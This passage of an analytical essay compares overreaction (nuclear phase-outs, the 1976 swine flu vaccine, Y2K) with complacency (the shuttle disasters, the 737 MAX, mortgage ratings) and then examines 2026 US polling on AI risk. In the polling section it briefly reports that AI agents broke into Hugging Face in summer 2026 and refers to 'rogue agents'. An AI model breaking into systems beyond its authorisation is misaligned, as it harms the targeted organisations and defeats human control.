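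The other reply is that Fukushima didn't cause the phase-out. The government and the electricity companies had already agreed to one in June 2000, when they capped the reactors' lifetime output at the equivalent of an average life of 32 years, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. Under that plan, most of the eight oldest reactors would probably have closed within a few years of 2011 anyway. Jarvis and colleagues compare what happened with a scenario in which they all kept running, so their figure includes the cost of the older policy as well as the cost of the 2011 panic.

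This objection weakens the case as an example of sudden alarm, but it is a weak defense of the policy, because closing a working reactor early has the same effect on air pollution whenever the government made the decision. The older plan was also partly a response to a visible disaster. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country in 1986 and turned many Germans against nuclear power.

The best defence of the nuclear phase-out is that it was popular, with 81% of Germans still in favour in 2015, and helped sustain support for an expensive move to renewable energy. Yet Germany could have pursued the same goal by closing coal plants first. It probably didn't because the nuclear danger was more visible. People saw a reactor building explode on television, but the 1,100 people who died each year from the extra coal smoke can't be individually identified. In the view of the Toulouse School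 of Economics, the government would have made the same choice even if it had seen the figures.

### Japan's cold homes

Japan had better reasons for fear. The Fukushima accident had happened there, under a regulator that a parliamentary inquiry later found too close to the industry, and other reactors stood on coasts exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis. Reactors that stopped for routine inspection stayed shut, and by May 2012 none was running, although the government had not ordered them all to close permanently.

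Electricity companies replaced the lost power mainly with imported fuel and raised their prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used regional differences in the price increases to estimate how many deaths the increases caused. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in Tokyo's region, which had relied on nuclear power for 28% of its electricity, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Regulators had to approve the increases, so changes in household demand are less likely to have caused them.

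A 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3% after about two months, which fits the time people took to receive and pay their bills. Most Japanese homes in the study used electric heating. Death rates rose in very cold weather, and rose further when electricity had recently become more expensive. Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. If people elsewhere in Japan responded the same way to similar weather, the national total would be over 4,500.

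Higher oil prices may have caused some of those deaths, since they also pushed up electricity bills. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

Neidell and colleagues compare their figures with the deaths from the accident, citing 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. An earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. That claim depends on the national extrapolation, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities they studied are fewer than the accident's total of 1,362. Neidell told Pethokoukis in *Faster Please the Podcast 11* that they later dropped the title after "a lot of pushback".

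A deeper flaw in the comparison is that stopping the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. If the shutdown caused about 1,100 deaths a year nationally, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima nearly every year to save as many lives as were lost. The shutdown compares better in financial terms. Replacement power cost Japan about 3.1 trillion yen a year, and estimates of the cost of Fukushima run from 35 to 80 trillion yen, so on money alone the shutdown would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 11 to 26 years. By the time of the shutdown, Japan had had one such accident in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power, but a rate based on a single event is very uncertain.

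A halt of some months, while engineers checked the other plants against the lessons of Fukushima, therefore looks proportionate, but one of several years is much harder to defend, at least for reactors that faced less danger from the sea. In both countries the harm came mostly from whatever replaced the feared technology, which had received little attention in the public debate. A regulator that withdraws an AI model after an incident should find out what the model's users will switch to.

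### A vaccine for an epidemic that never came

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey began to fall ill with influenza, and one died in early February after leaving his sickbed for a night march. Laboratories found that he and several others had an unfamiliar virus related to one found in pigs. Many scientists thought a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic. Later tests showed that the new virus had infected about 230 soldiers at the base, 13 of whom became seriously ill, so it could clearly pass from person to person. Searches outside Fort Dix found no spread.

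David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control, proposed vaccinating the entire population, arguing that the government could bear an unnecessary expense more easily than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford announced the campaign on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and in mid-December officials suspended the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues estimated in 1979 that the vaccine had caused slightly less than one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 400 cases.

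The official inquiry, *The Swine Flu Affair* by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978), found that experts had privately estimated the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Sencer's memo gave the president no such estimate.

Even the lowest of those estimates makes the decision in March look sensible. The fairly mild pandemic of 1968 killed about 100,000 Americans, or 500 per million. A 2% chance of a repeat means 10 expected deaths per million people, and a vaccine that prevented half of them would save five lives per million. The nerve disorder, which nobody foresaw in March, affected about 10 people per million vaccinated and killed roughly one in twenty of them, or half a person per million. On these rough figures, vaccinating everyone would prevent ten times as many deaths as it caused.

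The same figures make the decision in October look much worse. The vaccine would kill more people than it saved if the chance of a pandemic had fallen below about 0.2%. By then the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, and British researchers who infected volunteers with the virus had seen only mild illness. Nobody had produced a new estimate of the odds. Neustadt and Fineberg's most useful criticism is that officials decided more than they needed to in March. They could have ordered the vaccine at once and waited until the autumn to decide whether to inject it, but they treated the two as one decision and set no conditions for reconsidering it.

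Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the campaign in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that influenza can spread faster than a government can distribute a vaccine from a stockpile, so waiting for a second outbreak might have meant vaccinating people too late. This is a serious argument for vaccinating early when the risk is high, but it is less persuasive after seven months without a case, particularly for healthy young adults, whom officials could have left until last.

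Sencer lost his job, and the federal government, which had accepted liability because insurers would not, faced thousands of claims. There is little evidence for the common claim that the affair damaged trust in vaccines for a generation. The share of Americans over 65 who had a flu vaccination rose from about a third in 1989 to nearly two-thirds by the late 1990s, though nobody knows what it would have been without the memory of 1976. Officials seem to have learned from the affair, since in the 2009 influenza pandemic the American government ordered vaccine first and separately announced the decision to use it.

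### The quiet first of January

The year 2000 computer problem began with an undisputed software flaw, not a disaster. Many programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Experts disagreed about whether this would produce a few wrong dates or stop banks, hospitals and power stations. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, and the consultancy Gartner's estimates for the whole world ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

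Very little went wrong on 1 January. The ground system for some American spy satellites failed for a time, and a few shops and offices had trouble with payments and records. One of the more serious errors was discovered months later in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated pregnant women's ages and given more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

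Programmers took the quiet as proof that their repairs had worked, while sceptics concluded that the danger had been imaginary. But if the repairs were thorough, a quiet day was almost certain whether or not the danger had been real. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to one, and it gave neither group a good reason to change its view.

Places that made few repairs provide better evidence. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that they did about as well as everyone else. A US Senate committee had worried about Italy and Russia, which started late and spent little, but neither had serious trouble. In September 1999, only 28% of American school systems had finished repairing their most important computers. Over a million small American firms had done nothing, but on the first working day of 2000 the Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about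 computer trouble, close to the usual number. Quiggin thought most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke. He attributed the overspending partly to incentives, because managers risked blame for a failure but not for an unnecessary repair.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Russia depended less on networked computers than the United States did. Countries that started late could also buy software that American and European suppliers had already corrected, so their own spending doesn't show the full cost of the repairs they benefited from. And a school can write cheques by hand if its payroll program fails for two days, but an air traffic controller has no such fallback.

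Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the problem, presented the programmers' side in a 2017 lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, giving examples of faults that engineers had found and removed in time. These examples are better evidence than how little went wrong on 1 January 2000, because they show what would have failed. They don't show how often the failures would have been serious, and few organisations published their repair records in a form that would let anyone count the serious ones.

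Spending to check systems that could kill people or stop payments was probably proportionate, since those failures would have been serious and hard to fix quickly. Replacing ordinary office equipment to obtain a certificate of compliance was probably an overreaction. AI developers will face the same dispute over whether the work was needed whenever they fix a dangerous flaw before release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the danger was real unless the developers publish what they found.

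### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often governments overreact. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner tried to count the overreactions. The report's first volume, published in 2001, consisted of warnings that governments wrongly ignored, and the agency acknowledged that the lack of cases where governments overreacted was a gap.

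Hansen and Tickner looked for regulatory false positives, cases where a government regulated as a precaution and the regulation later turned out to be unnecessary. They found 88 examples in the literature that critics of precaution had put forward. After examining each one, they accepted only four: the swine flu campaign, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on food irradiation, and the American response to southern corn leaf blight. They concluded that fear of false positives is misplaced and that such cases are rare compared with neglected warnings.

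Hansen and Tickner rejected the other 84 cases. In many, the risk turned out to be real, and in others scientists had not yet settled the question. Some alarms had never led to regulation. In the rest, a government had reduced one risk but increased another, which they classed as a trade-off rather than a false positive.

The finding is a reason to distrust lists of supposed scares, which critics had evidently copied from one another without much care. The alarms that never led to regulation are also evidence against the idea that public fear reliably produces rules. But the criteria are too narrow to catch a disproportionate response to a real danger. The German phase-out reduced the real risk of nuclear accidents but increased air pollution. Because the risk was real, the phase-out would not count as a false positive, even if the added pollution killed 1,100 people a year and the benefit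 was very small.

The criteria also depend on how a policy turned out. The order for swine flu vaccine counts as a mistake because no pandemic came, although it was probably a good decision in March 1976. The criteria exclude cases that scientists haven't settled, some of which may prove to be false positives.

The audit also cannot show that overreaction is rarer than neglect. Critics chose the 88 cases because they made good stories against regulation, and the agency chose most of the other cases in its two volumes because they were neglected warnings. Neither collection is a sample of all the warnings that governments received, so comparing them is of little use for estimating how often each error occurs.

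A study of adopted regulations also misses precautions that don't take the form of regulations, such as a drug regulator's delays or a company's decision to abandon a useful product because it expects a long fight for approval. Critics of precaution can seldom name the products that never appeared. With AI, the missing cases would include models that a developer delayed or cancelled after a frightening test but that would have done no harm, and the developer may never learn which models those were.

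## Technologies where clean records bred false confidence

Alarm usually starts with a visible failure, while complacency tends to build slowly as people come to treat a run of good results as proof that a known fault is harmless. The best-documented example is the American space shuttle. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, in both cases after years of flying shuttles with the fault that eventually caused the accident.

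### The seals on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers had not expected hot gas to touch either ring. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, came to accept that hot gas was reaching the rings.

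The damage first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, when gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. Engineers later calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA treated the difference as a safety margin. Then, on a flight in April 1985, a ring failed to seal at all. Gas burned 0.171 inches into it, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and damaged the backup ring behind it. Managers decided that the pressure in the pre-launch leak test had been too low to reveal the bad ring, so they raised it and kept flying.

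The stronger test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas could reach the rings through these holes. The boosters' nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights after tests at the lowest pressure and on 88% after tests at the highest. NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but wanted to be sure that every joint passed.

In July 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on launches. The commission counted six consecutive waivers of that constraint before Challenger's last flight. In December, Thiokol's Brian Russell recommended closing the problem in the tracking system while his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When the commission's chairman asked why, Russell said he had been asked to do it.

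The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that shuttle managers had mostly followed the rules rather than broken them to keep to a schedule. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, engineers widened the range of damage they considered normal, and they recorded each step in the proper reviews with the required signatures. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" (*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, 2006).

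The waivers fit her argument because the rules allowed them, but other evidence fits it less well. NASA's rules required the centre that managed the boosters to tell senior managers about a launch constraint, and it did not. According to the Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the people who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the seals, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed launching in such cold weather.

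### One chance in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

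The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight, but that record did little to settle whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights had a 79% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 100, and were almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those flights.

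Better evidence was available from other rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature rockets might fail 1 time in 50, and that special care might bring this below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew and that crewed flights had been far more successful. By the time the shuttle program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

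The shuttle's record was also less clean than it looked. On one flight, gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because an experiment had shown that a ring would fail only if the cut was three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam was never supposed to crack. NASA counted a burned ring as a pass because the shuttle returned safely, but it was a failed test, with a high likelihood ratio in the terms used earlier.

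### Foam on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas got in through the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing the crew of seven.

NASA's specifications prohibited the shuttle's tank from shedding debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) reports that debris hit the shuttle on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. NASA gradually stopped treating such strikes as a threat and came to treat the tile repairs as routine maintenance. It began to call the strikes "in-family", meaning that it had seen and understood similar ones before.

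NASA had nearly lost a shuttle this way in 1988, when debris knocked a tile off Atlantis. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, which may have kept hot gas from burning through. Mission control had the Atlantis crew inspect the damage with a camera, but in 2003 managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of Columbia's wing. Like the people in Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments, they seem to have concluded from Atlantis that shuttles survive debris.

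Foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch fatally damaged the space shuttle Columbia. Three months earlier, foam from the same part of the tank had damaged a booster on another flight. Managers approved the next flight partly on the grounds that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which a large piece was known to have come off that spot. But only those three flights provided evidence about what happens when a large piece comes off. Even if a large piece had a 63% chance of destroying the shuttle each time it came off, all three flights would still survive about 5% of the time.

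NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the foam would stay on. It left out three known losses by starting its count after them. The board reviewed all the photographs and found that foam had come off the left side of that area on 7 of the 72 flights with usable images, or about 10%.

An AI company's safety record needs the same scrutiny. If a model has found a stranger's password only three times, a million ordinary conversations are weak evidence about what it will do when it finds another.

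### Why the lesson of 1986 faded

After losing Challenger, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the boosters and changing how it managed the programme. It then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle, and many of the reforms weakened. NASA created a central safety office but never gave it the direct authority the presidential commission had recommended. The shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in about a decade, and NASA cut safety staff and handed more work to contractors. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia found that NASA still had no systematic way to spot trends in its faults. It also thought the number of reforms had encouraged people to believe the shuttle was safe.

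NASA was also under schedule pressure again. It wanted to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 2004, and every delay threatened that date. But schedule pressure doesn't fully explain why NASA kept flying despite the foam problem, because in the same years it stopped flights, sometimes for months, to fix faulty wiring and cracked parts in the shuttles' fuel lines and supports. Engineers could see how those faults might destroy a shuttle. They had come to see foam as a nuisance because it had not destroyed a shuttle on earlier flights, which was weak evidence that it was safe.

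Schedule pressure mattered most where the danger was unclear. Once managers had classified foam as a minor problem, the schedule gave them a reason not to check whether they were right. After a foam strike in October 2002, they postponed the deadline for explaining it until after the next two shuttle flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, managers reversed the burden of proof by asking worried engineers to show that flying was unsafe. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, and NASA's Lawrence Mulloy replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" In both cases, the engineers lacked the data to prove the danger, largely because NASA had never thought the problem serious enough to pay for the tests.

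Feynman compared the shuttle launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia board rejected the comparison because a player knows the gun may fire, whereas NASA's managers believed the risk was small. Vaughan, too, describes the Challenger and Columbia accidents as a "gradual slide into disaster", but she largely wrote the board's chapter comparing them, so the board's agreement with her is not independent support. If Vaughan and the board are right, punishing reckless managers would have prevented little. An independent team with the money to fire foam at a wing panel would have had a better chance of preventing the Columbia accident. The board's investigators ran that test after the accident, and the foam blew a large hole in the panel.

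### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

NASA misjudged faults that had not yet killed anyone. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), made a similar misjudgement after a crash that killed 189 people. On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air dived into the Java Sea. A faulty sensor had led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

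The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 telling crews how to respond. In December it estimated the remaining risk at as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing changed nothing. The FAA nevertheless let the plane fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The House Transportation Committee published the FAA's estimate in December 2019.

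The decision to keep the planes flying is easier to understand than a forecast of 15 crashes makes it look in hindsight, because the forecast covered several decades and an eventual fleet of about 4,800 planes, most of which Boeing had not yet built. If each plane flew for 30 years, the forecast implied one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single plane. Around 350 planes were flying at the end of 2018, so at that rate one would be expected to crash about every 27 years. Boeing had promised new software within months, and the chance of a crash over eight months would be only about 2%.

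According to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, that figure depended on the assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds. If only half of them did, the risk would be 50 times as high, with a crash expected every six or seven months, and the expected number of deaths over eight months would rise from about 4 to about 200. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

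The evidence for the guess was poor. By December, two crews were known to have met the fault in flight, and one had crashed. The other had flown the same Lion Air plane the day before and landed safely, but with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Neither crew had read the directive, so a success rate of one in two was probably too pessimistic. But a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and the House committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), says he considered the result catastrophic. In Ethiopia, the crew switched off the system as instructed, according to the preliminary accident report, but the plane was going too fast for them to correct its angle by hand.

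The first 737 MAX crash was less persuasive than it should have been because people could blame it on other causes. Lion Air had a poor safety record, its mechanics had installed a faulty sensor, and the previous crew had landed the plane despite the same fault. Earlier 737 models had flown safely for decades, and Boeing and the FAA relied on that experience in assuming that pilots would recognise the problem quickly. But those models did not have MCAS, so their safety record applied to a different system.

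Boeing had been losing sales to a new Airbus and had promised customers that their 737 pilots would not need simulator training for the MAX. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots did. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor feature, which left pilots less prepared for it. The FAA had also delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, grounding the plane would have been expensive for Boeing and embarrassing for the FAA, so both had reason to welcome an optimistic guess about pilots.

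China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. Bad maintenance at one airline might explain one crash, but it could hardly explain two similar ones at different airlines on different continents. So a single vivid failure does not necessarily cause alarm if officials can attribute it to the user. An AI company can likewise blame the customer when its model causes harm in a system the customer built badly.

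### Top ratings for risky mortgages

Unlike the shuttle and the 737 MAX, which had given warnings, mortgage investments before 2008 had a record that looked clean, because American house prices had not fallen nationwide for a full year since the 1930s. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold slices of the bundle as bonds. Investors in each slice lost money only after every slice below it was wiped out. Rating agencies such as Moody's used statistical models of default to decide how much of each bundle deserved the top rating, triple-A.

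An invented example shows why the safest mortgage bonds were so sensitive to a national fall in house prices. Suppose the top slice of a 100-loan bundle loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If each loan has a 5% chance of default and the loans are independent, the top slice has about a one in 50 million chance of losing money. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a national fall in house prices, which would raise every loan's risk of default to 25%. The average default rate rises only from 5% to 5.4%, but the top slice now has about a one in 60 chance of losing money. A model fitted to years without a national fall could therefore predict ordinary defaults well and still greatly underestimate the risk of the safest bonds.

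Before the US housing crash, analysts knew how damaging a fall in house prices would be. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2005 report by the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which predicted that if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, 17% of the money in a typical bundle of risky loans would be lost. That prediction was reasonably accurate, but the bank gave the scenario only a 5% chance. House prices then fell by about 27% between 2006 and 2012.

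A 17% loss would have spared many of the original top slices. But banks had also gathered the lower slices of many bundles into new bonds, and the agencies rated most of each new bond triple-A, assuming that the lower slices would not all fail together, which they did in a national slump. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

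The ratings mattered so much because other rules relied on them. An American bank had to hold $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 if it held the same loans as a triple-A bond. Many pension funds could buy only highly rated bonds. A mistake in the rating model therefore allowed banks to borrow more against mortgages and cautious investors to buy them.

The agencies also had a financial reason to give high ratings, because the banks that sold the bonds paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) helps separate the effect of this pressure from that of the weak inference. It compares the ratings one agency's model produced for 916 of the repackaged bonds with the ratings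 the agency actually gave. The agency had often made the triple-A portion larger than its model allowed, and the usual measures of risk did not explain the difference.

The model was wrong even without those adjustments. Banks such as Lehman, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept large amounts of mortgage debt and lost heavily on it. They would hardly have kept it if they had known that the ratings were false. Fees probably made the ratings worse, but many people with their own money at stake also believed that house prices would not fall everywhere at once.

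### Cases chosen because they ended badly

On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers considered whether cold damaged the seals, but they mistakenly looked only at flights with damage. The temperatures of those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. When the presidential commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 31°F.

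A history that includes only disasters has the same gap. In October 1985, a Thiokol manager opened a report on the seals with the word "HELP!", which now seems prophetic. To judge how much attention it deserved, we would need to know how many equally desperate reports concerned parts that never failed. By the time Columbia was lost, NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. Two of the risks it accepted over the years led to disasters. Many of the others may have been reasonable to accept, and with some NASA may have been lucky.

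Even known failures can be a biased sample. Five of the seven known foam losses from the same part of the tank happened on Columbia's flights, which at first looked suspicious. The board concluded that Columbia had more often carried a camera that could record them. Similarly, an AI developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results may look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

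The disasters therefore show that a clean record can produce complacency, and Germany's reactor closures show that a visible failure can produce alarm. Neither set of cases shows how often this happens, and neither does Hansen and Tickner's audit. Combining the two sets does not help, because historians chose the cases in both for how they turned out.

A fair sample would have to come from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as NASA's register of accepted risks or the FAA's risk assessments. Researchers would pick decisions from it at random, including those to delay or ground a vehicle. Engineers who did not know what happened next would then estimate each risk from the information available at the time and judge whether the response was too weak or too strong. The sample would also have to be large, because a few dozen decisions with a 1% risk each could easily all turn out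 well. With numerical forecasts like the FAA's, researchers could also compare the total number of predicted accidents with the number that occurred.

Credit ratings can be checked against outcomes, because agencies publish them in advance and later report how many of the rated bonds defaulted. Companies with triple-A ratings have very rarely defaulted within a few years, so the top rating had some value. Moody's records of corporate defaults go back to 1920 and include the Great Depression, but its mortgage models relied on a much shorter and calmer period. That period's clean record misled people because it did not include the conditions that later caused the mortgage losses.

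## Public opinion on AI and the charge of crying wolf

Polls can show fairly well how the public responded to AI incidents and warnings, because pollsters write their questions before they know the answers, whereas historians choose their cases after they know how things ended. Polls can't show whether the response was right. If the incidents of summer 2026 alarmed people, concern should have risen afterwards, and if years of warnings had worn people out, it should have fallen.

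### Fear of losing control, before and after the break-ins

On the most relevant question, public concern stayed about the same. In October 2026, 62% of American voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity. About the same share of adults had said so in August 2025, eleven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In that earlier survey of 4,446 adults, 77% also feared that people would use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% feared that it would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

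Reuters/Ipsos also asked several times in 2026 whether AI was having a good or bad effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who said bad rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as large, chance could plausibly explain a change of up to about 4 points, including this one. Half of the respondents in September weren't sure or didn't answer, so the summer's news could have influenced many undecided people.

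Other pollsters have repeated their questions, and some of their results changed much more. The Quinnipiac figures below come from Birnbaum (2026), *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*. The environmental figures come from Boston 25 News, *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, and the figures on the end of humanity come from YouGov, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

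| What people said | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| I am very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment | AP-NORC | 41% (2025) | 53% (2026) |
| I am concerned that AI will end humanity (liberals) | YouGov | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
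| I am concerned that AI will end humanity (conservatives) | YouGov | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

Quinnipiac found that people had grown more worried about their jobs and daily lives, even though nothing dramatic was happening. The summer's break-ins can't explain the increase, because Quinnipiac interviewed its 1,397 adults in mid-March 2026.

Concern about extinction rose only among liberals, which suggests that party politics had more to do with the rise than the incidents did. Liberals and conservatives had the same news about the break-in at Hugging Face, but Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have influenced his supporters. Even so, conservatives were about as concerned in 2026 as in 2023. They were the group most likely to tire of the warnings, so their steady level of concern suggests that three years of warnings had not worn people out.

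### A third, or nearly three quarters

Polls from autumn 2026 can support the claim that Americans are terrified of AI or that they are fairly calm about it. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Two weeks later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Both figures can be accurate, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could sensibly be concerned about it and also deny that the risk is high.

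The answer options also affect poll results. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, so almost everyone chose a side. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll three weeks earlier, the shares were 39% and 11%. The differences of 18 and 31 points should not be read as a change in opinion over those three weeks.

The early polls are also hard to compare with those from 2026. In July 2023, 72% of 1,001 people preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. By September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing, and 13% called it a bad thing. The two polls asked different questions, and nearly a third of the 2026 sample gave no opinion, so the lower figure may not reflect fatigue. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which sponsored the 2023 poll, also favours a cautious approach to AI, and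 this may have influenced how it worded the questions.

Other polls from that autumn show that the public wants AI to develop more slowly. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even after a summer of rogue agents, more worried about people using the models to harm others.

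### Experiments with headlines

Polls taken before and after an event can't separate its effect from everything else that happened in the meantime. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of reading something because researchers decide at random who reads what. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and published them in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and some about its benefits.

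Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. So a warning does alarm people a little, at least when they are questioned a few minutes later.

Testing for fatigue would need a different design. Researchers could tell half the participants about earlier warnings that came to nothing, give everyone the same new warning, and see whether that half took it less seriously. They would also need to follow participants for weeks, because the flat Reuters/Ipsos figures don't rule out a jump in fear in July that wore off by October.

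### Data centres on the ballot

A legislator who reads that 62% of voters fear losing control of AI will want to know how many of them vote on the issue. Hardly any seem to have done so in the November 2026 midterms. According to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39% of voters in CNN's exit poll named the economy as their top issue, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. These figures add up to 100%, so AI was probably not on the list of options.

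Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, became an election issue. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, mostly bans, moratoriums or zoning limits, and reports that opponents won all but two.

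But voters could call any number of issues a major factor. About nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living, according to CBS News's exit poll overview (2026). When people had to pick the single most important issue facing the country in an October NBC poll, 3% picked AI data centres. Reason replies that nobody would have picked them in 2024, and that anger about data centres is partly anger about electricity prices, which a pollster would count under the cost of living. Both points are fair, though the second also means that the vote was less about AI.

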